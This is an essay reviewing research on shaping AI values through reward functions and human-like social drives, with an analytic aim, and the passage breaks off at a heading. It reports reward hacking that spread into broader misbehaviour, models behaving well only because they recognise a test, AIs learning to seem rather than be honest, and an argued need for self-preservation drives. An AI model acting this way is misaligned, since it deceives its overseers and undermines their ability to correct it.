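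Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated prediction from concern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get 3 each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent gives a weight of λ (lambda) to its partner's payoff and 1 − λ to its own. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating costs the agent 1 + q on average and benefits the partner by 4 − q. The agent should therefore cooperate when

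λ(4 − q) > (1 − λ)(1 + q), which simplifies to λ > (1 + q)/5

The threshold is 0.2 against a partner who always defects and 0.4 against one who always cooperates, because defecting gains more against a cooperator.

Pairs of agents with λ = 0 almost never cooperated, even when they could infer each other's character from past moves. In pairs with the same ability and λ = 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. But when an agent with λ = 0.6 met a selfish one, it kept cooperating and scored about 5 points less per round. The formula predicts this, since 0.6 is far above 0.2. Knowing that the partner would defect didn't protect the agent, because it didn't reduce how much the partner's payoff counted.

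Foresight increased cooperation with one kind of partner and reduced it with another. With λ = 0.3, looking two moves ahead instead of one raised an agent's cooperation from 47 to 95 per cent against a partner that copied its last move. When the partner had the same λ and didn't reliably return favours, looking three moves ahead reduced mutual cooperation from 20 to 14 per cent. This fits Byrnes's view that clever agents without much goodwill will cooperate when it benefits them.

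Together, these experiments leave little doubt that a reward term can determine whether an agent helps others. They are weaker evidence that nothing else could, because the selfish agents were in a corridor five squares long, with no language, stories or years of company from which to learn concern. Someone who expects values to grow out of human culture wouldn't expect these agents to develop them.

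The simulations also gave the experimenters each agent's exact energy or payoff, which engineers won't have in the real world. In *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, Kingsford (2022) tried to compute a social reward from real faces and voices. The computed reward had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's ratings of 437 short video clips.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

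Even an agent with the right reward function can learn the wrong goal, as the theory of diverging learned drives predicts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and pits, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

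The reward function was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the game, reports that a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have gained even that small advantage by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function, which matters more for a brain-like AI because such an AI would use it to choose between plans. The value function assigned a high value to the end of a level, with no detectable difference when a coin was visible. The researchers then let the agent walk through the wall at the end. The value function was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent's behaviour and its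 value function therefore reflected different goals, both wrong. An AI that used its value function to choose every move would presumably have stopped at the wall.

In another game, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, as if keys were valuable in themselves.

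More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was moved in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level was enough to make an agent look for them everywhere. But in both cases the researchers knew which two goals the agent might confuse. Someone training an AI to care about people would have to think of every easier goal that had earned the same rewards.

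*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare examples may not be enough to correct a wrong goal, and proposes a way to find such examples automatically. Suppose a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner misses at most 1 per cent of the available reward. If training stops once the mouse is within 1 per cent of the best possible score, it may never correct the mistake. In the proposed method, a second program keeps searching for mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese will then meet more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

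An agent that does nearly as well as possible against a perfect opponent of this kind will provably do nearly as well as possible in any mixture of the same mazes. Actual opponents are imperfect, and agents trained with them still sometimes learned the wrong goal, though less often than with ordinary training. The guarantee also requires the reward function to be right in the rare cases, and it covers only situations that the opponent can create. Neither condition would be easy to meet for an AI that acts in the real world and invents new technology.

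Researchers have since begun to predict which goals an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to find one object, and the other 96 learned to find one and then another. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it. The training had never required the agents to choose between objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score and used the scores to predict which object in a pair an agent would choose more often. They were right for about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back.

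The agents mostly judged by shape, whereas an agent in the 2021 experiments, trained to find a yellow line, preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time. This makes it hard to predict which feature of a reward an agent will come to value. The order of training also mattered. If both goals were crosses, for example, the agent came to value crosses more and learned less about the second goal's colour.

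The values the agents learned in the first stage also persisted through the second. This is some evidence against Byrnes's rough advice that designers should mostly forget about an AI's childhood. But the old goal object was absent from the second-stage mazes, so the agents had no chance to learn that it had become worthless. Similarly, an animal that no longer sees the light that used to precede juice can't learn that the juice has stopped. By contrast, an AI that had learned to value honesty would still encounter situations where it could be honest, and it would notice if honesty stopped bringing any reward.

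### Human-like representations

An AI that represents the world as people do should learn human values more easily. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using agents that repeatedly chose between actions described in text. Rewards were based on people's judgements of the actions, and the experiments covered ten aspects of human values, including ethics, honesty and fairness. The researchers also asked people and several language models how similar the actions were. Agents whose measure of similarity was closer to people's were better at judging new actions and safer while they were still learning.

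Suppose an agent knows that people rate stealing a purse at −1 but has never considered stealing a phone. If it sees the two as 90 per cent similar, it will estimate stealing a phone at −0.9 and avoid it. If it groups stealing a phone with answering one, it may have to steal a phone to learn how people rate it.

The agents wanted to do what people approved of because the experimenters had made approval the reward. If the experimenters had reversed the reward's sign, the agent with the more human-like representation would have estimated the reward for stealing a phone at +0.9 and stolen it immediately. Human-like representations help an agent understand human values, and therefore learn them if its reward function favours them, but they would be just as useful to an agent whose reward function favoured the opposite.

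*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways neuroscience could make AI safer. One is to train AI systems on brain data so that their representations become more like ours. The survey lists working out the brain's reward functions as a separate project, and making an AI's representations more like ours wouldn't tell us what those functions are.

### Values learned from text

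Language models are the strongest evidence that an AI can pick up human values without human drives. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, scored only on how well it predicts. Nothing in that score corresponds to sympathy, guilt or hunger. Yet the resulting models can discuss a moral dilemma, explain why a joke was cruel, and usually carry out a request as the person intended.

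Byrnes accepts much of this. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he gives the example of asking a coding assistant to make sure a file has no memory leaks. The assistant could satisfy the request by deleting everything in the file, but it will seldom do that. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for the absence of leaks might well delete everything, and Byrnes says everyone in AI took such failures for granted before chatbots became popular.

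This fits Millidge's proposal about values and language. But to predict text well, a language model must be able to continue both a villain's speech and a saint's, so it learns something closer to a repertoire of characters than a set of values. Developers use further training, much of it based on rewards, to make one of those characters the default.

Training by reward can undo some of the behaviour that developers wanted. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study in which learning to cheat for reward led a model to misbehave more widely. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways, so rewarding it for cheating also made it more like such people. An agent not trained on human writing might have learned only that particular way of cheating.

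The same kind of connection can also improve a model's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test built around fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behaved well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

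Giving advice to others improved the model's own conduct, which is encouraging because it suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of right answers. But such generalization isn't dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

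It is also unclear whether a language model that behaves well is motivated by human values or only behaves as if it were. Researchers try to test this by creating situations where good behavior no longer benefits the model, but a model trained on descriptions of such tests may recognize one and behave well for that reason.

### Whether advanced AI will be brain-like

Byrnes thinks that the good behaviour of language models tells us little about brain-like AI. He says the models' abilities come overwhelmingly from a kind of imitation unlike anything in biology, which he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A model that has learned to predict what a helpful person would write next can write it without needing a reason to be helpful.

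People don't automatically copy the behaviour they learn to predict in others. A child who sees a neighbour cheat at cards learns to predict that the neighbour will cheat, but the child won't start cheating without some motive, such as wanting to win or to impress the neighbour. In Byrnes's account, a brain-like AI could likewise read every book that a language model has read and understand kindness perfectly without wanting to be kind.

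This seems a sound reason not to assume that values learned from text would carry over to a brain-like AI. It matters less if language models can do everything a brain-like AI could, since nobody would then need one. Byrnes therefore also argues that imitation can't provide its safety benefits without limiting ability. He thinks that language models, unlike human societies, can't really figure things out beyond what people already know how to do. He writes that people developed language, science and a world economy from nothing, and that billions of today's language models couldn't do this even in thousands of years. As a more practical example, he says they couldn't found a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue over several years without human help. In 2026, he expected superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, but acknowledged that it might take more or less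 time.

By the end of 2026, AI systems developed from language models had made discoveries that are hard to reconcile with such a limit. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to solve certain puzzles even approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

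Progress on practical work has also been fast, though less complete. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. The agent still fell short in most projects, and a freelance project is a much smaller undertaking than running a company for years.

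Byrnes's premise is therefore much weaker than it looked at the start of 2026. An AI evidently doesn't have to be brain-like to make important discoveries, at least in mathematics, where proofs can be checked. He could still be right that brain-like AI will eventually do better, particularly at long projects in which nobody can check each step, but the record of language models no longer gives that forecast much support.

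He could reply that the newest systems made their discoveries through reinforcement learning and that imitation only got them started. If so, he would have been right about the limits of imitation, but his argument would also apply to language models. The more of a model's ability comes from reward, the less its developers can rely on the values it absorbed from text, and the more they need to know what it is learning from their rewards. If more of the ability comes from imitation than he thinks, good behaviour learned from text may limit capability less than he fears. Developers use both kinds of training, so a finished model's abilities don't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers would have to vary the amount of each and see how the model's abilities and values change.

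Language models could also speed up the development of brain-like AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 per cent without help, twice the share in March. Byrnes underrated language models, but if agents like these discover a learning algorithm closer to the brain's, developers may have to decide what to put in its reward function sooner than he expected.

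## Building human social drives into a brain-like AI

If a brain-like AI's wants come from its reward function, one way to make it kind is to find out which parts of the human reward function make people kind and give the AI something similar. Byrnes has worked on this plan for years. Researchers would first learn how human social instincts operate in the hypothalamus and brainstem. They would then build these instincts into an AI, weakening or removing the ones behind spite, teenage rebellion and the lust for power. They might also make compassion stronger than it is in any person.

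### Instincts or goals

Byrnes calls a brain-like AI with human social drives a social-instinct AGI. He contrasts it with a controlled AGI, whose designers decide what goal it should have and then try to give it that goal. The goal might be to design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, to do whatever its supervisor asks, or to work out people's deepest values and act on them. Most proposals for aligning AI aim for a controlled AGI.

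Designers would trust a controlled AI because they knew its goal. They wouldn't know in any detail what a social-instinct AI wanted, much as parents don't know what a baby will want at thirty, but they would trust it because its wants had grown out of the same drives that sometimes make people altruistic.

Social instincts could also help an AI with questions its designers never thought of. When people meet an unfamiliar moral question, they look at it in different ways, compare it with familiar cases and notice which ways of seeing it make them care. Byrnes thinks an AI with similar drives could do the same. A controlled AI would have to rely on a goal its designers chose before the question came up.

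In 2022, Byrnes recommended working on both strategies. They can be combined, since tools for inspecting an AI's goals would help to debug its social instincts, and social instincts might restrain an AI that had misunderstood its task. Nobody knows whether either strategy is feasible. People show that social instincts can produce some kindness, but there is no example in nature of a controlled AGI. It is also unclear which kind of AI would be better, though Byrnes expected this to become clearer as researchers worked out the details.

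He has since become much more pessimistic about choosing goals directly. In his 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that he has ideas for making a brain-like AI pursue something simple, something it can check immediately, or something connected with people's feelings. He doesn't know how to make it pursue a complicated goal described in ordinary language, such as doing what people would want if they knew more. For example, researchers who want a plan for making superintelligence safe might manage to build an AI that aims to please people with its answer. But this AI would try to be convincing, and wrong plans can evidently convince even experts, since they disagree about which plans are right.

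A weakness of the social-instinct strategy is that what we know about people may not apply to an AI that differs from them. Such an AI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might have ten times as many artificial neurons as would fit in a skull. Its instincts would probably be incomplete too. Byrnes suggests that researchers might realistically hope to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of human social behaviour. They would then need a theory of how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which he compares to a whole textbook that nobody has written. The cases of early damage to the prefrontal cortex suggest that much of this theory would have to be about learning.

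### How fixed circuits respond to learned concepts

Shard theorists point out that the genome can't specify where in the cortex a learned concept, such as "friend", will form. Byrnes pictures the contents of the cortex as a huge list of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Yet a pattern that stands for being insulted has to trigger the right innate reaction.

Byrnes treats this as a case of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the problem of how symbols inside a thinking system connect to the things they stand for. In Asterisk, Marblestone gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but his hypothalamus has no representation of scientists, or even of admiration.

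Cannell's correlation-guided proxy matching is one answer to this problem, and Byrnes's is similar. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains many thought assessors, small learned circuits that he places mainly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one receives many patterns from the cortex and learns to predict one signal in the steering subsystem, such as the signal for goosebumps or crying. Its output goes to the steering subsystem along a fixed route. The genome therefore doesn't have to specify which patterns matter, only which signal each assessor should learn to predict.

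Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved to show that a fight or a chase is only play, as a dog's play bow does. Experimenters have found laughter circuits in rats by tickling them, and Byrnes suggests that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when it detects mild signs of danger but no sign of serious trouble. This innate rule is enough to make a baby laugh at being tickled, but it doesn't explain why an adult laughs at a pun, which the hypothalamus can't recognize.

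A small calculation shows how an assessor could fill the gap. Suppose that in one baby's cortex, pattern 4071 has come to stand for peekaboo and pattern 9226 for the kitchen. The baby's parents play peekaboo in the kitchen, and the hypothalamus triggers a laugh each time. At other times the baby just sits in the kitchen. The assessor gives each pattern a weight, starting at zero, and makes its prediction by adding up the weights of the active patterns. A laugh counts as 1 and no laugh as 0. After each event, each active pattern's weight moves by half the prediction error.

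| Event | Predicted | Actual | Weight of 4071 after | Weight of 9226 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peekaboo in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Peekaboo in the kitchen | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Kitchen only | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

With more experience, the weight of 4071 approaches 1 and the weight of 9226 approaches 0. The assessor has found the pattern for peekaboo, although the genome did not identify it. In another baby, peekaboo might be pattern 20,558, and the same procedure would find that one instead.

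As the child grows, the cortex learns more abstract patterns, including ones for social threats that turn out to be harmless. These patterns also help predict laughter, so the assessor gives them weight. The steering subsystem can then act on the assessor's prediction even when its own detectors find nothing, which is how a remark could make someone laugh without being tickled.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of thought assessors. In his account, one of them is the value function, which predicts how rewarding a thought will turn out to be. An AI whose only assessor was a value function could still learn to plan, but its reward function would have no access to what the AI was thinking about.

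Several findings make this kind of mechanism plausible. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a computer model of how infants could learn from simple innate detectors. The model uses a detector for one object making another move to learn what hands look like, then uses hands and an innate face detector to learn where people are looking. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, as one would expect if the brain trained many assessors separately. Young songbirds remember an older bird's song and practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. But none of these findings shows that the human brain has an assessor for friendship, and Marblestone says that Byrnes's ideas about particular social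 instincts are not yet fully worked out, either as biology or as algorithms.

### From someone else's feelings to a reward

Byrnes used these parts to explain sympathy in a 2024 post, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Suppose that you notice your colleague Zoe, who looks miserable. In somewhat simplified form, he proposes that the following happens:

1. Innate detectors in your brainstem respond to Zoe's face, voice or walk, and switch on a signal that you are thinking of another person. A thought assessor has learned to predict this signal, so remembering Zoe when she is away can switch it on too.
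2. The signal briefly turns your attention away from the state of your own body, for a fraction of a second. Your concepts of feelings, which normally have to fit what you yourself are feeling, can now settle into whatever fits Zoe, and your concept of misery becomes active.
3. Another assessor has learned from your own experience that this concept goes with displeasure, so it predicts displeasure.
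4. Because the signal from step 1 is on, the steering subsystem treats this prediction as information about Zoe's feelings.
5. The steering subsystem then issues a reward or a penalty. Its sign depends on whether Zoe counts as a friend or an enemy, and its size depends on how important the encounter seems.

In symbols, the last step comes to something like this:

R = a × f × d

Here d is how good or bad Zoe seems to feel, from −1 to 1, and f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. The factor a is physiological arousal, which rises when more seems to be at stake. When a = 1, if Zoe is a friend with f = 0.8 and she seems miserable (d = −0.5), you receive a penalty of 0.4. If she is also your boss and a = 2, the penalty is 0.8. If she is instead an enemy with f = −0.8 and a = 1, her misery gives you a reward of 0.4.

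This mechanism avoids the problem with Millidge's account of empathy. In the example of the cut hand, each wince at someone else's injury counted as a mistake, so the reaction faded. In Byrnes's account, the assessor in step 3 learns only while you are paying attention to your own body, so it doesn't unlearn its response to Zoe's misery. The steering subsystem then issues a real penalty, so your value function correctly predicts one. Millidge could still be right that people understand others' feelings by reusing what they have learned from their own, but making the reaction last takes innate machinery.

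The mechanism can respond only to feelings. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, your steering subsystem can't use this, because it has innate signals for pain, pleasure and arousal but not for saxophones. Byrnes therefore predicts that no social instinct responds directly to what other people see or think, and finds that this fits everyday experience.

He originally supposed that the wish to be liked needed a circuit of its own, but now thinks it comes from the circuit for sympathy. The brainstem seems to have a detector for eye contact, and when Zoe looks you in the eye, she is almost certainly thinking about you. The same is true when she walks up and says hello. The circuit is therefore especially active at moments when her feelings are likely to be about you. If she looks pleased at such a moment, you get a reward, and you gradually learn to want her to be pleased with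 you. In *Social drives 1*, a 2025 post, Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **You see them as a friend** | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| **You see them as an enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick fights |

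Thoughts alone can trigger these rewards, and Byrnes uses a spider to explain why. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for a spider that someone knows is behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider brought a penalty, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. A thought assessor solves this by penalizing the thought of the spider too. In the same way, people can feel sympathy for a friend in another country.

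People can also get a faint approval reward by imagining how a friend would react to seeing them now. Byrnes suspects that many people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that pride and much of a person's self-image come from it. Someone whose friends admire honesty may therefore get a small reward for being honest when nobody is watching. Such a reward would be valuable in an AI, because a penalty for being caught lying gives it no reason to be honest when nobody is watching.

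Byrnes thinks an AI can and should do without the schadenfreude and provocation rewards. A designer could remove them from the formula by never letting f fall below zero, so that an enemy's misery would bring a reward of 0 instead of 0.4. He expects this to have side effects, although there may be ways around them. One might be a change in how the AI treats people who break social norms. A reader pointed out that approval reward doesn't explain how people first came to punish those who break harmless rules, such as rules about fashion. Byrnes replied that the practice may have begun with people treating anyone who got in their way as an enemy. If so, an AI without the hostile rewards might be less inclined to punish rule-breakers, which many people would consider an improvement.

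### How much is conjecture

Byrnes regards the innate detectors and learned predictors in this account as "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the idea that a brief shift of attention lets the brain read other people's feelings, though the idea was fairly new when he wrote. He calls the circuit that produces sympathy and approval much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. A preprint version he posted in May 2026, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, still offers only a sketch of an answer.

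As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the neurons that would classify people as friends or enemies. He suggests that experimenters could look for the signal in step 1 by identifying the brain's innate face detector and then studying each place it sends its output. Experiments on rats offer some indirect support for his circuit, since rats will free another rat from a trap, but only when they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes concedes that this behavior doesn't require his circuit, because rats might simply find other rats' happy squeaks rewarding.

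Some people are compassionate without caring much about being liked, and others are the reverse. This is awkward for the account, because if a single circuit produces both motives, people with more of one might be expected to have more of the other. Byrnes replies that the balance depends on when a person's circuit tends to fire. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people across the room will mostly learn to want approval. Someone who notices everyone but avoids eye contact because it is overwhelming, as he thinks many autistic people do, will mostly learn compassion. This is possible, but it means the theory can fit almost any combination of the two motives, so observing how people behave won't do much to test it.

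### Three ingredients for an AI

In the 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines that some group has built a powerful but ruthless brain-like AI, and that its programmers ask him what code to write instead. He lists three ingredients they would need.

The AI needs concepts of human emotions, with labels that the reward function can use. Programmers could copy the brain by giving the AI human-like emotions of its own and letting it learn to recognize them in people. Yoshida and Man did something like this on a tiny scale with their expression-reading agent. Programmers could instead have the AI watch many videos of people, so that it forms concepts of emotions in order to predict what people will do, and then find and label those concepts inside it. They could also write the concepts by hand, but Byrnes suspects this makes little sense. Listing the emotions would be easy compared with connecting each one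 to all the sights, sounds and situations that go with it, and the AI has to learn those connections.

Byrnes leans towards finding and labelling the concepts, but he isn't sure how the labels should change as the AI keeps learning. LeCun's fixed cost module had a similar problem. All three options would be easier with a complete model of human emotions, but nobody has one, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon.

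The AI must also use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Byrnes thinks the only plausible way to arrange this is to copy the brain's approach. Programmers would install detectors for faces and speech, which ordinary machine learning can already provide, and use them to direct the AI's attention to people and their feelings. They would probably also reward the AI for paying attention to people. The detectors in human brains seem to respond to appealing animals as well, but Byrnes is inclined to tune the AI's detectors to people alone. The AI would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to.

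Finally, thoughts about people's feelings must produce sympathy and approval rewards. Videos could supply the experience needed for sympathy but not for approval, because the people in them aren't thinking about the AI. For approval, the AI would have to interact with live people, perhaps by solving a problem for someone who then says "great!" Unlike parents, who can't control whom their teenagers admire, programmers could choose whose approval counted by using software that recognizes particular people.

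However, choosing whom the AI wants to please doesn't determine what it will do to please them. Suppose the AI wants the approval of Hugh, who values honesty. Hugh approves only when the AI comes across well to him, but it sometimes does so without being honest. Byrnes expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest affects people's reactions more immediately. The report-writing AI had the same problem when its teacher could reward only the reports that the teacher believed.

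Byrnes therefore prefers to start from something the AI likes for reasons unrelated to approval. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other people who love it, and may come to take pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, an AI with an innate dislike of confusion might come to admire clear and truthful people and take pride in being clear and truthful itself. Byrnes thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty. But he admits that this is a very roundabout way to make an AI honest, and that he is still unsure about some of the details. He also suspects that the approach appeals to him partly because it is familiar.

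### Other plans that borrow from brains

Several researchers have proposed borrowing something other than Byrnes's pair of rewards, ranging from a single instinct to an entire brain.

Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2025 that AI should have something like a maternal instinct. Marblestone reports in Asterisk that Hinton became more optimistic about alignment because this instinct lets a baby strongly influence its far more intelligent and powerful mother. Weaker minds rarely have such influence over stronger ones. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding", but thinks Byrnes's framework could turn it into a research programme.

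The animal evidence is somewhat encouraging for this programme. Small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus control parenting, and the vole experiments suggest that parental care is separate from other social drives, so it might be possible to copy it alone. LeCun's design already has a place for such a drive in its intrinsic cost module, where he wants to hard-wire discomfort at people's pain. But Hinton's idea faces the same difficulty as LeCun's, because someone would still have to write the code for the drive. Animals also usually direct parental care at their own young, so engineers would have to make the AI's version respond to everybody. And good mothers often overrule their babies, which most adults would not want an AI to do to them.

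*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) starts from a wider set of drives. It informally divides human values into values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, it draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, grief and play. An AI would begin with a rough model of these and refine it by observing people and studying their books and films.

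They start there because an AI learning human values from behaviour needs an initial guess, and a better guess means fewer mistakes as it learns. They imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family dog is nutritious but fails to recognize what the dog means to the family. A robot that began with some idea of attachment might not have to learn this by making the mistake.

Sarma and Hay describe the mammalian values both as a first guess about what people want and as the AI's own core goal structure, which are very different designs. If the values are only a guess about people, the AI can understand rage without feeling it, but it needs some other motive to serve people. Supplying that motive is the main problem for anyone who wants to choose an AI's goals directly. If the values are the AI's own, it has a motive to care, but it also has rage unless someone removes it. A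 follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), calls the three-part division one possible way to frame the problem and acknowledges major controversies in the fields it draws on.

In 2017, Jilk and colleagues proposed giving an AI human social instincts and then raising it in a family. They argued that likeness to the brain is itself an advantage, because people know a great deal about human drives and could use this knowledge to foresee dangers and plan the AI's training. They also suggested that drives towards social interaction may be essential for developing intelligence. Byrnes fears that developers will leave out all the social drives, which they couldn't do if this suggestion is right. But the drives they kept wouldn't have to include caring about people, any more than the built-in interest in human speech that Byrnes thinks an AI may need.

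One co-author no longer thinks this approach is adequate. They now expect that the first human-like AI probably won't have the helpful instincts, because these are so hard to work out. They add that even people with normal instincts often behave badly outside the societies that restrain them.

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) proposes a weaker standard than most alignment researchers want. An AI would count as aligned if its behaviour were almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affected, which is about what we expect of decent people and trained animals. Minai argues that nothing better is possible, because the autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning that make an AI useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. He would make AI more like an animal in its architecture and drives, so that people and AIs could understand each other's minds. He compares correcting a model's values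 after training to trying to civilize an adult who was raised by wolves, so he would teach an AI ethics in stages from the beginning.

Minai and Byrnes agree that innate drives are important but want different ones. Minai thinks any generally intelligent agent needs a drive for self-preservation, from which others such as dominance-seeking develop, whereas Byrnes hopes to leave out the lust for power. Minai also puts more trust in early training. He hopes to embed values so deeply that the AI would find violating them intolerable, although he accepts that even this could fail under stress. The standard of "almost always acceptable" is also less reassuring for a powerful AI than for a human neighbour, because the AI could do far more damage on the rare occasions when it failed. It is therefore important to ask how such drives would hold up in a more powerful mind.

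Whole brain emulation would copy a person's drives along with everything else. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Daniel Eth argued in 2017 that emulation is probably the best path to safe AGI, especially if the people emulated are particularly moral. Engineers wouldn't have to solve the symbol grounding problem, because the person's brain would already have solved it. A sufficiently accurate copy would include the connections between the person's concept of a friend and their innate reactions. The review adds that an AI only loosely modelled on the brain might be less safe than an exact copy, because it could lack some of the brain's safeguards. Jilk and colleagues replied that it will probably be hard to prove anything about the safety of any AGI.

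Emulation has the opposite drawback to Byrnes's plan. Engineers who don't understand how the drives work can't safely remove the unpleasant ones, so they would have to accept the chosen person's spite and vanity as well as that person's kindness. They would also need to scan and simulate an entire brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. If research on the cortex advanced faster than this work, someone could use the cortex's learning algorithm in an AI before anyone could copy a whole person. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes considers a world where this has happened, so he treats emulation as having already failed or come too late.

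### Reward function design as a field

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that designing reward functions that make an AI care about people should be an established speciality, which it is not yet. The reward function is a tiny part of a program but has an enormous effect on what the program learns to do. If a programmer swaps AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing, the same learning algorithm will become superhumanly good at losing. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximize it.

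He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience. Researchers interested in AI mostly study how the cortex and basal ganglia learn from rewards, and he says almost none study how the hypothalamus and brainstem compute those rewards. He gives LeCun, Hawkins, and Silver and Sutton credit for at least proposing something, although he thinks their proposals would fail.

Byrnes is right that the topic has been neglected, but less than he suggests. Existing work includes the survey by Mineault and colleagues, theoretical work on comparing reward functions, and experiments on agents with social rewards. Those agents came closest to what Byrnes wants, but real people's feelings are much harder to measure than a simulated partner's energy.

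Developers of language models also design rewards, some of them fairly complex. One reader of Byrnes's post noted that a developer may write a long description of good conduct and have another language model judge behaviour against it. The reader agreed that this doesn't amount to a field of reward function design, because most researchers study the results of a few existing methods and seldom try different reward functions. Such a judge solves part of the symbol grounding problem, since it can recognize an insult or a kindness in a conversation. But it scores what the AI says and does, and wouldn't by itself reward a brain-like AI for thinking that a friend is happy.

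Neuroscience laboratories have begun to find some of the circuits behind social drives. Besides the work on loneliness in mice, a group at Caltech has identified hypothalamic neurons that combine a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating. Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, which would extend Lim and colleagues' work on one gene in voles. He thinks that testing Byrnes's theory properly would require very large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and that these would probably take more than a few years to produce results. In the scenario Byrnes is planning for, rival groups would match the first brain-like AI within a year or two at most, so most of this research would have to be finished before that AI existed.

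## Whether human-like drives would stay benign in a more powerful mind

Even if the research succeeds, and a brain-like AI starts out with accurate copies of the drives behind sympathy and approval and none of those behind spite, things could still go wrong. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes several ways this could happen. Byrnes presents some of them as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, in which neither wins every exchange.

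### Whom the AI would care about

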